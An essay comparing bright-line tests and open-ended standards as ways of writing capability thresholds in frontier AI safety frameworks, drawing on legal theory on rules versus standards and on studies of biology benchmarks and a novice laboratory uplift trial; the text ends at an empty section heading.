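# Bright-Line Tests and Open-Ended Standards in Capability Thresholds for Frontier AI

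## What a capability threshold is and the two ways of writing one

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that a company or lawmaker names in advance and at which stronger safeguards must apply. The safeguards may be filters that block misuse, tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which would let a thief run it), monitoring, or a halt to development. Most existing thresholds concern help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The companies that build frontier models, which are the most capable models, publish their thresholds in safety frameworks that several governments now require.

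A threshold can be either a fixed test with a score, which anyone with the results can check, or a description of a dangerous ability, in which case someone has to judge whether a given model has it.

### The if-then commitment

Both forms fit the same formula: if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and if Y is not ready, the developer delays. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) applies the formula to biological and chemical weapons. Suppose a model's advice could give someone without expertise a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting that advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the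 model refuse.

Capability thresholds are appealing partly because people can agree to them without agreeing on how close the danger is. People who expect a dangerous ability soon can also expect safeguards soon, while anyone who thinks it will never arrive can expect to pay for little more than some testing.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea with the researcher Paul Christiano in 2023. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such company policy, effective 19 September, and a week later METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general scheme. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define thresholds beyond which risks would be unacceptable without further measures (Pistillo, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*,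 2025). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compared the frameworks of 2025 and found none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

Lawmakers also took up the scheme. In a look back at its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU AI Act among the measures that now call on frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in all three places.

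### From a catastrophe to a test score

Nobody can test directly for a catastrophe. A company has to work back from the harm it fears to something it can measure, and the biological case in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains every step. (That is the version of April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it.)

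Setting a capability threshold starts with identifying a harm. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The next step is a threat model, an account of who could cause that harm with an AI system and by what steps. In this case, an attacker with only basic technical training and no state backing makes a known biological agent. OpenAI divides the work into ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

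Under this threat model, an AI model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it can give such novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the weapon. Assistance is counterfactual if it lets them do more than they could have done with the tools available in 2021. The common word for this difference is uplift.

Proxy tasks then stand in for the ability, because testing the ability itself would be dangerous or too expensive. OpenAI checks whether the model can supply critical and sensitive information at each of the five stages, including advice on laboratory work that has gone wrong. The last part is an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance for each automated test and that suggests the model may have reached High.

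The Carnegie Endowment primer shows how far practical tests are from the ideal experiment. That experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment, the internet and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that has no model. Nobody can run it. A laboratory trial with a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties comes closest, but it is slow and costly. Another approach is to have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. Most testing at the time of the primer was cruder still and consisted of questions about biology and chemistry, which are strictly easier than making and releasing a weapon.

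If a model fails easy proxy tasks, it probably cannot coach a novice through the hard job, but passing them does not show that it can. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but the passes are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous.

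### Thresholds at different links

A threshold can sit at any link of this chain, and the usual names for the types mostly record which link its author chose.

A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may become. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds one in 10,000 per plant-year. For biological weapons, a company might accept at most, say, a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires one.

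An outcome threshold is defined in terms of the threat model. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a set of intolerable outcomes combined with scenarios in which someone uses a model to produce them. Testers ask whether the model could uniquely enable such a scenario. Under Meta's framework, for example, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, the company stops development if a model can uniquely enable at least one complete catastrophic scenario, and withholds release if the model gives significant uplift short of that.

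A capability threshold specifies something a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. A developer can also define the threshold as a score on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the ability.

Compute thresholds, which fall outside the chain, count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, because more computation has tended to produce more capable models. Developers can easily measure the count and forecast it early, but it doesn't show whether a model has a dangerous ability in biology, and a small model may have one that a larger model lacks. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to select models for closer examination.

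Thresholds closer to the harm better reflect what people care about but are harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues propose that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use threat models to work out which abilities would push the risk past that limit, and rely mainly on those abilities when making decisions. They also argue that companies seem to ask whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but neglect how likely that is, which can make their thresholds too restrictive. Capability thresholds are nonetheless the most common type in company frameworks.

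Some numbers in these frameworks measure safeguards rather than ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) separates thresholds for a dangerous ability from thresholds for acceptable deployment, which apply afterwards and concern whether the safeguards are good enough. xAI's target is for its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This is closer to a deployment threshold, although it looks like an ability threshold, because a model with expert knowledge of pathogens could meet it by refusing to share that knowledge.

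### Bright-line tests and open-ended standards

A bright-line test sets a threshold using a fixed, checkable fact, such as a score on a named task set or an amount of training compute. An open-ended standard describes a real-world ability or effect, and someone must judge from all the evidence whether a model has reached it. Lawyers call these rules and standards. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes them by whether the law's content is settled before people act, as with a rule, or afterward, as with a standard.

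Anthropic's first policy included one bright-line test and one open-ended standard, and a model could reach the same safety level by meeting either. The bright-line test concerned models that might copy themselves and survive without human help. A model showed early signs of this ability "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. The words "as defined by" make this a bright line, because the success rate alone determined whether a model met the test, whatever else the testers believed about it.

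The open-ended standard covered misuse, with biological weapons as the first concern. A model crossed it if access to the model would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. No test score determined whether a model had crossed it, and the company acknowledged that disagreements about the threat models remained. Nearly three years later, the biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still open-ended. It applies to systems able to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. A hypothetical bright-line version might say that a model crosses the threshold when it answers 80% of a named set of laboratory questions correctly.

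Bright lines and open-ended standards are the ends of a scale, and real thresholds lie at various points along it. The 50% line still required judgement, because someone had to decide when a model had completed a task and whether the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its best performance. Anthropic limited the second problem by counting only what a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training. OpenAI's biological standard includes a fixed element, the 2021 baseline, but also the word "meaningful", which has no fixed definition.

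Standards that look numerical are hard to classify because applying them can still require judgment. One of Anthropic's current thresholds for automated AI research depends on whether the rate of AI progress has doubled, yet someone has to estimate the rate without AI's contribution and decide whether automation plausibly caused the change. The 0.01% limit on biological risk is exact, but there is no accident record for AI from which to calculate whether a model exceeds it, so in practice experts would have to estimate. OpenAI uses exact scores to inform its decision on whether a model has reached High, but the decision itself "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the threshold is still an open-ended standard.

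UK government guidance, quoted by Pistillo, recommends thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". A threshold that meets this test is close to a bright line, even if it contains no number. By that measure, most of the industry uses open-ended standards. The Future of Life Institute found that the 2025 thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were mainly qualitative.

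### What the form leaves open

Writing a threshold as a bright line does not by itself make it strict, enforceable or independent of the company. Strictness depends on how little it takes to trigger the safeguards, and binding force depends on what the developer has to do once that happens. Under either form, any person or body, including the developer, can judge whether the threshold has been met.

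| What changes | Form, which stays the same | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Bright-line test on training compute | 10²⁵ operations, in the EU AI Act | 10²⁶ operations, in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked |
| Binding force | Open-ended standard on biological weapons | Anthropic, 2023: a commitment to pause if safeguards fall behind | Anthropic, 2026: industry-wide recommendations that the company does not promise to follow alone |
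| Who decides | Open-ended standard on dangerous abilities | OpenAI, 2025: an internal group advises and company leaders decide | Anthropic's proposal, 2026: third parties decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate |

A threshold's form is worth separating from the question of who controls it, because complaints about form are often about something else. A critic who distrusts the phrase "significantly help" may really object that the company interprets it for itself. A fixed score would not remove that objection if the same company picked the test and could replace it later.

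### Two kinds of error

In 2023 METR already doubted whether anyone could build tests that reliably catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A false alarm wastes time and money and restricts useful access. METR expected models to gain abilities that help with biological weapons together with ones that help medical research, so a filter against the first may also obstruct a vaccine laboratory. A missed warning leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs, which could lead to thousands of deaths on OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

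A cybersecurity case illustrates the burden of taking precautions before a developer knows whether a model has reached a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in August 2026 from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the highest level, Critical, for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Constantin put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold, so the precautions were justified.

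A fixed test and a judged standard will produce these errors at different rates and in different cases. When should a company or a lawmaker prefer each?

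## Rules and standards in legal theory

Lawyers debated the choice between rules and standards long before anyone tested an AI model. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 70 miles an hour, which is a rule, or faster than is reasonable, which is a standard. Most of the literature is about courts and government agencies, and parts of it fit capability thresholds poorly, but it shows what the choice depends on.

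### What makes a rule a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that the costs of rules and standards depend on whether the law is given its content before or after people act. Rules tend to cost more to create because lawmakers have to work out in advance what the law requires in each kind of case. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding what they may do and for the adjudicator who later judges what they did. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires. Under a standard, they have to predict how an adjudicator will decide.

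Timing is separate from detail. A rule can have one condition or hundreds, so some errors people blame on rules come only from keeping them simple. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, had already treated the precision of the law as a matter of costs and benefits. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), adapted their list of costs and applied it to the wording government agencies choose.

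Diver's main example is the retirement of airline pilots. The regulator wants pilots to stop flying once the accidents they might cause outweigh the cost of replacing them. It could write any of three texts:

- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No one may fly whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements match a disqualifying combination in a set of tables.

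Diver compares such texts on three qualities. A text is transparent if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone accepts, accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without too much effort, and congruent if applying it produces the results the regulator wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots and may leave some unfit ones flying. The tables might sort pilots accurately but be hard to use. "Unreasonable risk" looks the most congruent, but examiners will read it in different ways, and each misreading is an error too. Making a text more precise may therefore only replace errors in applying it with errors in drafting it.

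These qualities can be measured, at least roughly. Diver suggests giving a sample of users the same hypothetical cases. How often they agree with each other measures transparency, how often they agree with the regulator's intended answers measures congruence, and how long they take measures accessibility. A company could test a capability threshold the same way, by giving several evaluation teams the same set of test results. The UK guidance that asks for thresholds on which multiple observers would agree covers only transparency, which is of little use on its own. In Diver's example, a ban on pilots whose surnames end in a vowel would be perfectly transparent but unrelated to safety.

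Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains that even a well-drafted rule sometimes gives the wrong answer because rules generalise. A minimum driving age of 16 stands in for responsible driving, though some people below it would drive responsibly and some above it do not. A restaurant's "no dogs" rule excludes a well-behaved guide dog (over-inclusion) and, read literally, allows bears and pigs (under-inclusion). Someone applying the rule can look to its purpose and admit the guide dog, but anyone who does that every time is treating the rule as a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a rule exists only to the extent that people follow it even when doing so defeats its purpose. Better drafting can reduce the errors, but a rule that fits every known case may still meet one that its author could not have imagined. Cass Sunstein's *Problems With Rules* (1995) makes a similar criticism and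 adds that changing circumstances can make a rule outdated.

Under Schauer's account, a score in a safety framework is a bright-line test if the company must act on it even when it thinks the score is misleading, and a rule of thumb if the company may then set it aside. Anthropic's 50% line of 2023 was a bright-line test in this sense, while OpenAI's indicative thresholds are rules of thumb.

Schauer also notes that excusing a guide dog from a ban on dogs seems a smaller exercise of power than extending the ban to bears, though this depends on which mistakes by officials one fears more. For AI companies, exemptions probably deserve more outside scrutiny than extensions, because a developer that exempts its own model from a threshold saves time and money, while one that extends safeguards to a model below the threshold has to pay for them.

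### The driver at the railway crossing

The U.S. Supreme Court set a rule for drivers at railway crossings in 1927 and withdrew most of that rule seven years later. The 1927 case, *Baltimore & Ohio R. Co. v. Goodman*, concerned Nathan Goodman, who was driving a truck over a crossing when a train travelling at 60 miles an hour or more killed him. His widow sued the railway, arguing that a building beside the track had blocked his view until he was about 20 feet from the first rail, and a jury found for her. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle". Juries normally decide whether someone took reasonable care, but the Court thought that judges should settle the question themselves where they could lay down a clear duty.

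John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, stopped his truck before a crossing with four tracks and looked, but box cars on the nearest track blocked his view. He heard no bell or whistle, so he drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit the truck on the main track. The lower courts applied Holmes's rule and found for the railway without letting a jury decide. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co.* (1934), in an opinion by Justice Benjamin Cardozo.

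Cardozo objected that getting out to look might not work. Drivers rarely do it, and one who does will often learn nothing useful, because a train moving at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds and may arrive just as the driver returns to the truck. Pokora also had nowhere good to leave his truck. On the near track, the box cars might roll into it, and from the kerb, the walk back would take so long that his observation would be out of date. A driver who followed the rule could end up in more danger than one who drove across attentively.

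Holmes had based a general duty on a single accident, and the case could have been decided without that duty. Cardozo agreed with the result because Goodman had 18 feet in which the train was plainly visible and had failed to look. Cardozo still accepted that courts may turn customary precautions into law, but he warned them to be careful where there is "no background of experience" from which a rule could grow. In unusual situations, he thought the jury should decide.

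That warning applies with some force to frontier AI. Whoever writes the first fixed test for an ability has seen few or no models that might have it, and has no record of the harm the test is meant to prevent. Still, Cardozo's criticism of one bad rule does not establish that case-by-case judgement is good, since the railway cases came with no evidence that juries judged crossings well.

### Montana's speed limit

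Montana went the other way, from a standard to a rule. From 1955 to 1974, and again from 1995, the state had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars, according to 930 KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. People called the law "reasonable and prudent", but *Speed restrictions* (1997), in the Montana Code Annotated, required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper" given the traffic, brakes, vehicle weight, road and view ahead. Numerical limits applied at night, such as 65 miles an hour on interstates.

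In March 1996, a patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles an hour and gave him a ticket. The road was dry and almost empty, but narrow and hilly, with no shoulders. The officer thought 85 was too fast but did not say what speed would have been acceptable.

In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the state's Attorney General could not tell the Montana Supreme Court what speed would break the law. "I cannot give you a number," he told the judges. The statute listed factors but not how to weigh them, and the roughly 190 officers who patrolled the roads had no guidelines on where a violation began. The majority struck down the speed provision as too vague for a criminal law because drivers could not know in advance what it prohibited, and because the legislature had left a basic policy question to individual officers, judges and juries.

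The vote in *State v. Stanko* was 4–3, as Truck News reported in *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits*. Regnier, dissenting, began with the narrower question of whether the law was reasonably clear when applied to the conduct at issue. A standard can give no useful guidance on where the exact line falls and still be clear about extreme cases.

The legislature adopted numeric speed limits the following year. The Montana Code Annotated's *Speed restrictions* (2023) sets the limit at 80 miles an hour on rural interstates and 70 by day on most other highways, but still requires drivers to go slower when conditions make that reasonable and prudent.

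The constitutional argument does not carry over to a company's own safety framework, because breaking the framework is not a crime. However, a practical remark by the Montana Supreme Court does carry over. Working out a safe speed requires calculating sight and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally do before they put up a sign. A numerical limit lets experts do the calculation once and every driver use the result. This only helps if the result stays correct, and AI models change much more from year to year than a bend in a road does.

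### When a rule pays for itself

Kaplow's comparison of costs, together with Diver's point about errors, gives a simple condition. Let *D* be the extra cost of writing the rule instead of the standard. Let *a* be the amount that the rule saves each time someone applies it, and *e* the extra cost of its errors per case, counting both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. Over *N* cases the rule costs *D* more at the start and then returns *N* × (*a* − *e*). It is the cheaper choice when

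*N* > *D* / (*a* − *e*).

If *e* is larger than *a*, the rule is worse than the standard in every case, so it never becomes the better choice, however many cases arise. If judges applying the standard make worse errors than the rule does, *e* is negative and the rule becomes the better choice after fewer cases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fixed biology test costs $12 million to design and validate, while an open-ended standard costs $2 million to write. Running the test costs $0.2 million per model, while judging a model against the standard, with expert panels and a laboratory trial, costs $1.2 million. The test costs $10 million more to create but saves $1 million per model, so it breaks even at ten models if neither approach makes errors, though errors could change that result substantially.

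Now suppose that the test raises a false alarm for 10% of models and the experts do so for 4%, and that each false alarm costs $5 million. The test's extra false alarms therefore add an average of $0.3 million per model to the cost of using it. The test also lets through a dangerous model in 1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the experts.

| Illustrative assumption | Extra error cost of the test, per model | Net saving per model | Break-even |
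|---|---|---|---|
| Errors ignored | $0 | $1.0 million | 10 models |
| Each missed danger costs $100 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | 20 models |
| Each missed danger costs $1 billion | $2.3 million | −$1.3 million | Never |
| The same, but the experts miss 1.2% | −$1.7 million | $2.7 million | 4 models |

Only the experts' miss rate differs between the last two rows, and a difference of less than half a percentage point reverses the answer. With realistic stakes, the answer would be even more sensitive to the miss rate. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. With a loss of $100 billion, a difference of one in 100,000 in the chance of a miss is worth $1 million per model, which would cancel the whole saving in the example. Nobody can measure miss rates that finely. For catastrophic risks, the ordinary costs of drafting and testing should therefore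 have little influence on the choice, and most of the argument has to be about which form misses fewer dangerous models and why.

### Frontier AI, premise by premise

Frontier developers make few threshold determinations. METR lists twelve companies with published policies. If each tested four models a year in three areas of risk, they would make 144 determinations a year, far fewer than the number of drivers who pass a speed sign. That is close to the workload of the federal office that licensed American national banks, one of Diver's case studies. In the 1970s, the office received about 120 formal applications a year and decided them on vague criteria such as the needs of the community.

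Diver defended the vagueness of the licensing standard. He argued that licensing decisions are few, large and complicated, so a simple rule would often lead to the wrong result, and that a small central office can manage without one. A Senate committee was more critical and pointed to frequent disagreement among the office's reviewers. Deciding on a frontier model is more like granting a bank charter than issuing a speeding ticket, so Diver's reasoning favours standards for AI too.

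However, the number of models tested depends on how many companies share the test. A company that writes its own test and applies it to four models a year would need five years to reach the 20-model break-even point in the example. Twelve companies sharing a test, each applying it to four models a year, would reach that point in five months.

Standards also have an advantage when models vary and conditions change. Models differ in the tools they can use and in how developers release them, so a test that suits one may suit another badly. A test is also useful for only a limited time. Anthropic's models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so *N* has to count only the models assessed before a test stops being informative. Precise rules can outlast the conditions that justified them, and *Rules and Reversibility* argues that judges who apply such rules have little incentive to ask whether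 current conditions still warrant them.

The actual rule on pilots complicates this argument. The US aviation regulator adopted the age limit of 60 in 1959, when airlines were introducing jets and older pilots needed extensive retraining anyway. By 1983 that reason no longer applied, and training a replacement cost about $250,000. A law can treat a number as a presumption that the regulated party may rebut, but the regulator had refused every request for an exemption. Diver still thought it reasonable to keep the limit, partly because a medical panel had examined many other tests and found none that predicted a pilot's decline well enough to replace age. A crude rule is a poor choice only if a better alternative exists, and no one has yet shown that expert judgement identifies dangerous AI models more reliably than test scores do.

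The need to plan ahead favours rules. Diver could set this need aside for bank charters because the criteria served to select applicants, not to change how they behaved, but a capability threshold has to do both. Engineers must build security before a model needs it, and customers, investors and governments want to know when a developer might restrict or delay a product. If 200 such organisations each saved $20,000 by having a clear line, the $4 million total would lower the break-even point in the example from 20 models to 12. They would benefit only if they could forecast which side of the line a model will fall on. Developers can forecast training compute fairly well, but a score on a laboratory-skills test is harder to predict, so outsiders may know exactly where a fixed line is without knowing when a model will reach it.

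The strongest argument for rules is that whoever applies a standard may have an interest in the outcome. Montana's officers had little to gain from one reading of "reasonable" over another, but an AI company that interprets its own standard may lose months of sales if it decides that a model has crossed the threshold. Diver names a divergence between private and social preferences as one of two main causes of badly drafted regulations, and the same divergence can distort how a company applies its own standard. A fixed score leaves less room for this distortion, though a company may still choose an easy test or train its model towards a known one.

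Most of these premises are empirical. Anyone with access to the records could count determinations, measure how long tests stay informative and see how often test scores and expert panels disagree. Comparing companies' judgements with those of independent assessors who had the same evidence would show whether self-interest biases the result and by how much. Researchers could also find out whether developers prepare safeguards earlier when the threshold is a number. But how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed danger, and who should have the authority to decide, are questions of values.

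### Starting with principles

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) applies this literature to the regulation of frontier AI. It uses the term "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a duty to test for dangerous abilities under a named protocol is a rule. The two are ends of a spectrum, and the right point on it can differ from one requirement to the next.

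They use their framework to decide how specific each requirement should be at most and who should specify it. Lawmakers can add detail in legislation, regulators can add it in regulation, and standards bodies can add it in voluntary standards, which here means technical documents that companies choose to follow and that may contain many precise rules. They apply the framework to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights and responsible capability scaling, which means setting capability thresholds and acting on them.

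They advise starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Requirements should then become more specific over time. This advice rests on stated assumptions, several of which match the premises above. They assume that risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but can judge whether a company's practices are adequate, and that developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law demands. They accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

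A further assumption, that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, is by itself a reason against giving developers vague duties. The case for principles therefore depends heavily on the close oversight that is supposed to accompany them. If a government adopted the principles but delayed the oversight, the vague text would be left to developers to interpret, and they have the most to gain from a lenient reading.

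A principle in law is compatible with a bright-line test in a company's policy. A statute can require every frontier developer to set adequate thresholds, and a developer can comply by adopting a bright-line test. The law then leaves room for tests to improve, while each company's commitment stays specific enough for outsiders to check. The expected move towards more specific requirements may be harder to achieve. It has not happened yet at Anthropic, at least. The company's 2023 policy used a 50% score as the line for one ability, while its 2026 thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research both require judgement.

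## Over-inclusion: tests passed without the intended ability

A proxy task is over-inclusive if models can pass it without having the dangerous ability the threshold concerns. Under a bright-line test, every such pass is a false alarm that requires the developer to apply safeguards the model does not need. Under an open-ended standard, the people judging the model can discount the pass, but only if they have some idea why it is misleading.

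Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. A written exam on swimming strokes might rank candidates consistently, but a high score would not show that someone can swim. The same exam would be a good measure of knowledge about swimming, so validity depends on the conclusion drawn from the score. A virology quiz may likewise measure a model's knowledge of virology well and still be a poor guide to whether the model could help a novice complete a weapons project.

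A model can pass without the intended ability for at least four reasons:

- The task leaves out the hardest step of the real job.
- The answers were in the training data, so the model recalls what it was supposed to work out.
- The grader checks less than the job requires.
- The test covers written knowledge, while the job also takes practical skill.

AI researchers ran into this problem well before anyone wrote a safety framework. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a machine must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". People find this trivial, but Levesque expected that a machine would need common sense to do it. By 2019 language models got about 90% of such sentences right, apparently in part by picking up associations between words, yet they still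 made mistakes on other tasks that nobody with common sense would make.

### Biology on paper

Over-inclusion has affected decisions most in biology. Anthropic describes its position in early 2026 as a "zone of ambiguity", when passing the quick tests no longer showed whether the risk was high or low. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

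Most of the quick tests consist of written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the best known, covers problems virologists run into when experiments go wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, modelled a second test on it that covers how to carry out and troubleshoot common molecular biology methods, such as getting bacteria to take up DNA. The questions in both tests are hard. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. A later model that SecureBio tested before its release outscored every expert in the comparison.

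Scores this high make the tests less useful for telling models apart. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed results task by task in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but some hard ones still are, and recent models have improved most on those.

The questions also tend to be cleaner than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI reasoned that tests built from charts and images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations scientists deal with every day.

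### Biology at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared the written scores with what people could actually do. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

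Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

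The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

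The trial was less informative than Hong and colleagues had planned because the tasks were harder than expected. They had predicted success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

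This trial comes close to a direct check on a bright-line test. Suppose a company had decided that a model crosses the biological threshold when it outperforms most experts on the virology test. Under that rule, o3 would have crossed the threshold in early 2025. The trial included o3 a few months later, and novices with access to it and several rival models completed the central tasks no more often than novices with a search engine. The rule would therefore probably have raised a false alarm, although the wide interval leaves room for doubt.

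Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. Participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which makes the trial easier than the real job. But 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and a more practised user might have got much better help. A determined attacker would also have longer than the trial's eight weeks.

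### Why the scores and the trial disagree

The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which written questions can't test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Consistent with this, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the gap between 4.16 and 1.4 is only suggestive.

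However, manual skill accounts for less of the disagreement than it first seemed to. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before assembling anything. This step needs only a computer, so a model that excels at written biology should be good at it. The original trial had recorded that 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the rest had failed for lack of manual skill.

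Many of the 56 had requested several fragments, some right and some wrong. By their last attempt, 27 were using a wrong combination, and another four had the right fragments but the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the bench was therefore about 41% instead of the 21% that the original figures imply.

So the models had often given bad advice on a problem that could be solved in text, despite scoring at expert level on written tests. One reason may be that experts write the test questions in precise technical terms and include the relevant facts, while a novice may leave out an essential detail and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Zhang also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them. If the threat model concerns a novice, a written test that the model takes alone can therefore overstate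 uplift, even for the written part of the job.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and cope better with poor questions. They think a new trial could find more uplift. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more generally that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

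Anthropic's judgement has changed too. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of a higher threshold, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, encouraged Anthropic in its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* to run more tests with human participants and to develop new tests for the higher threshold with third parties.

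The 2025 trial does not show whether the September judgement is right, because it involved weaker models. Repeating it with current models would provide the most direct evidence. In its post, METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and notes that four new frontier models came out during the 2025 trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading set of written questions. Staff time was the larger obstacle, as the trial took four people more than a year.

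### Self-replication with the hard parts removed

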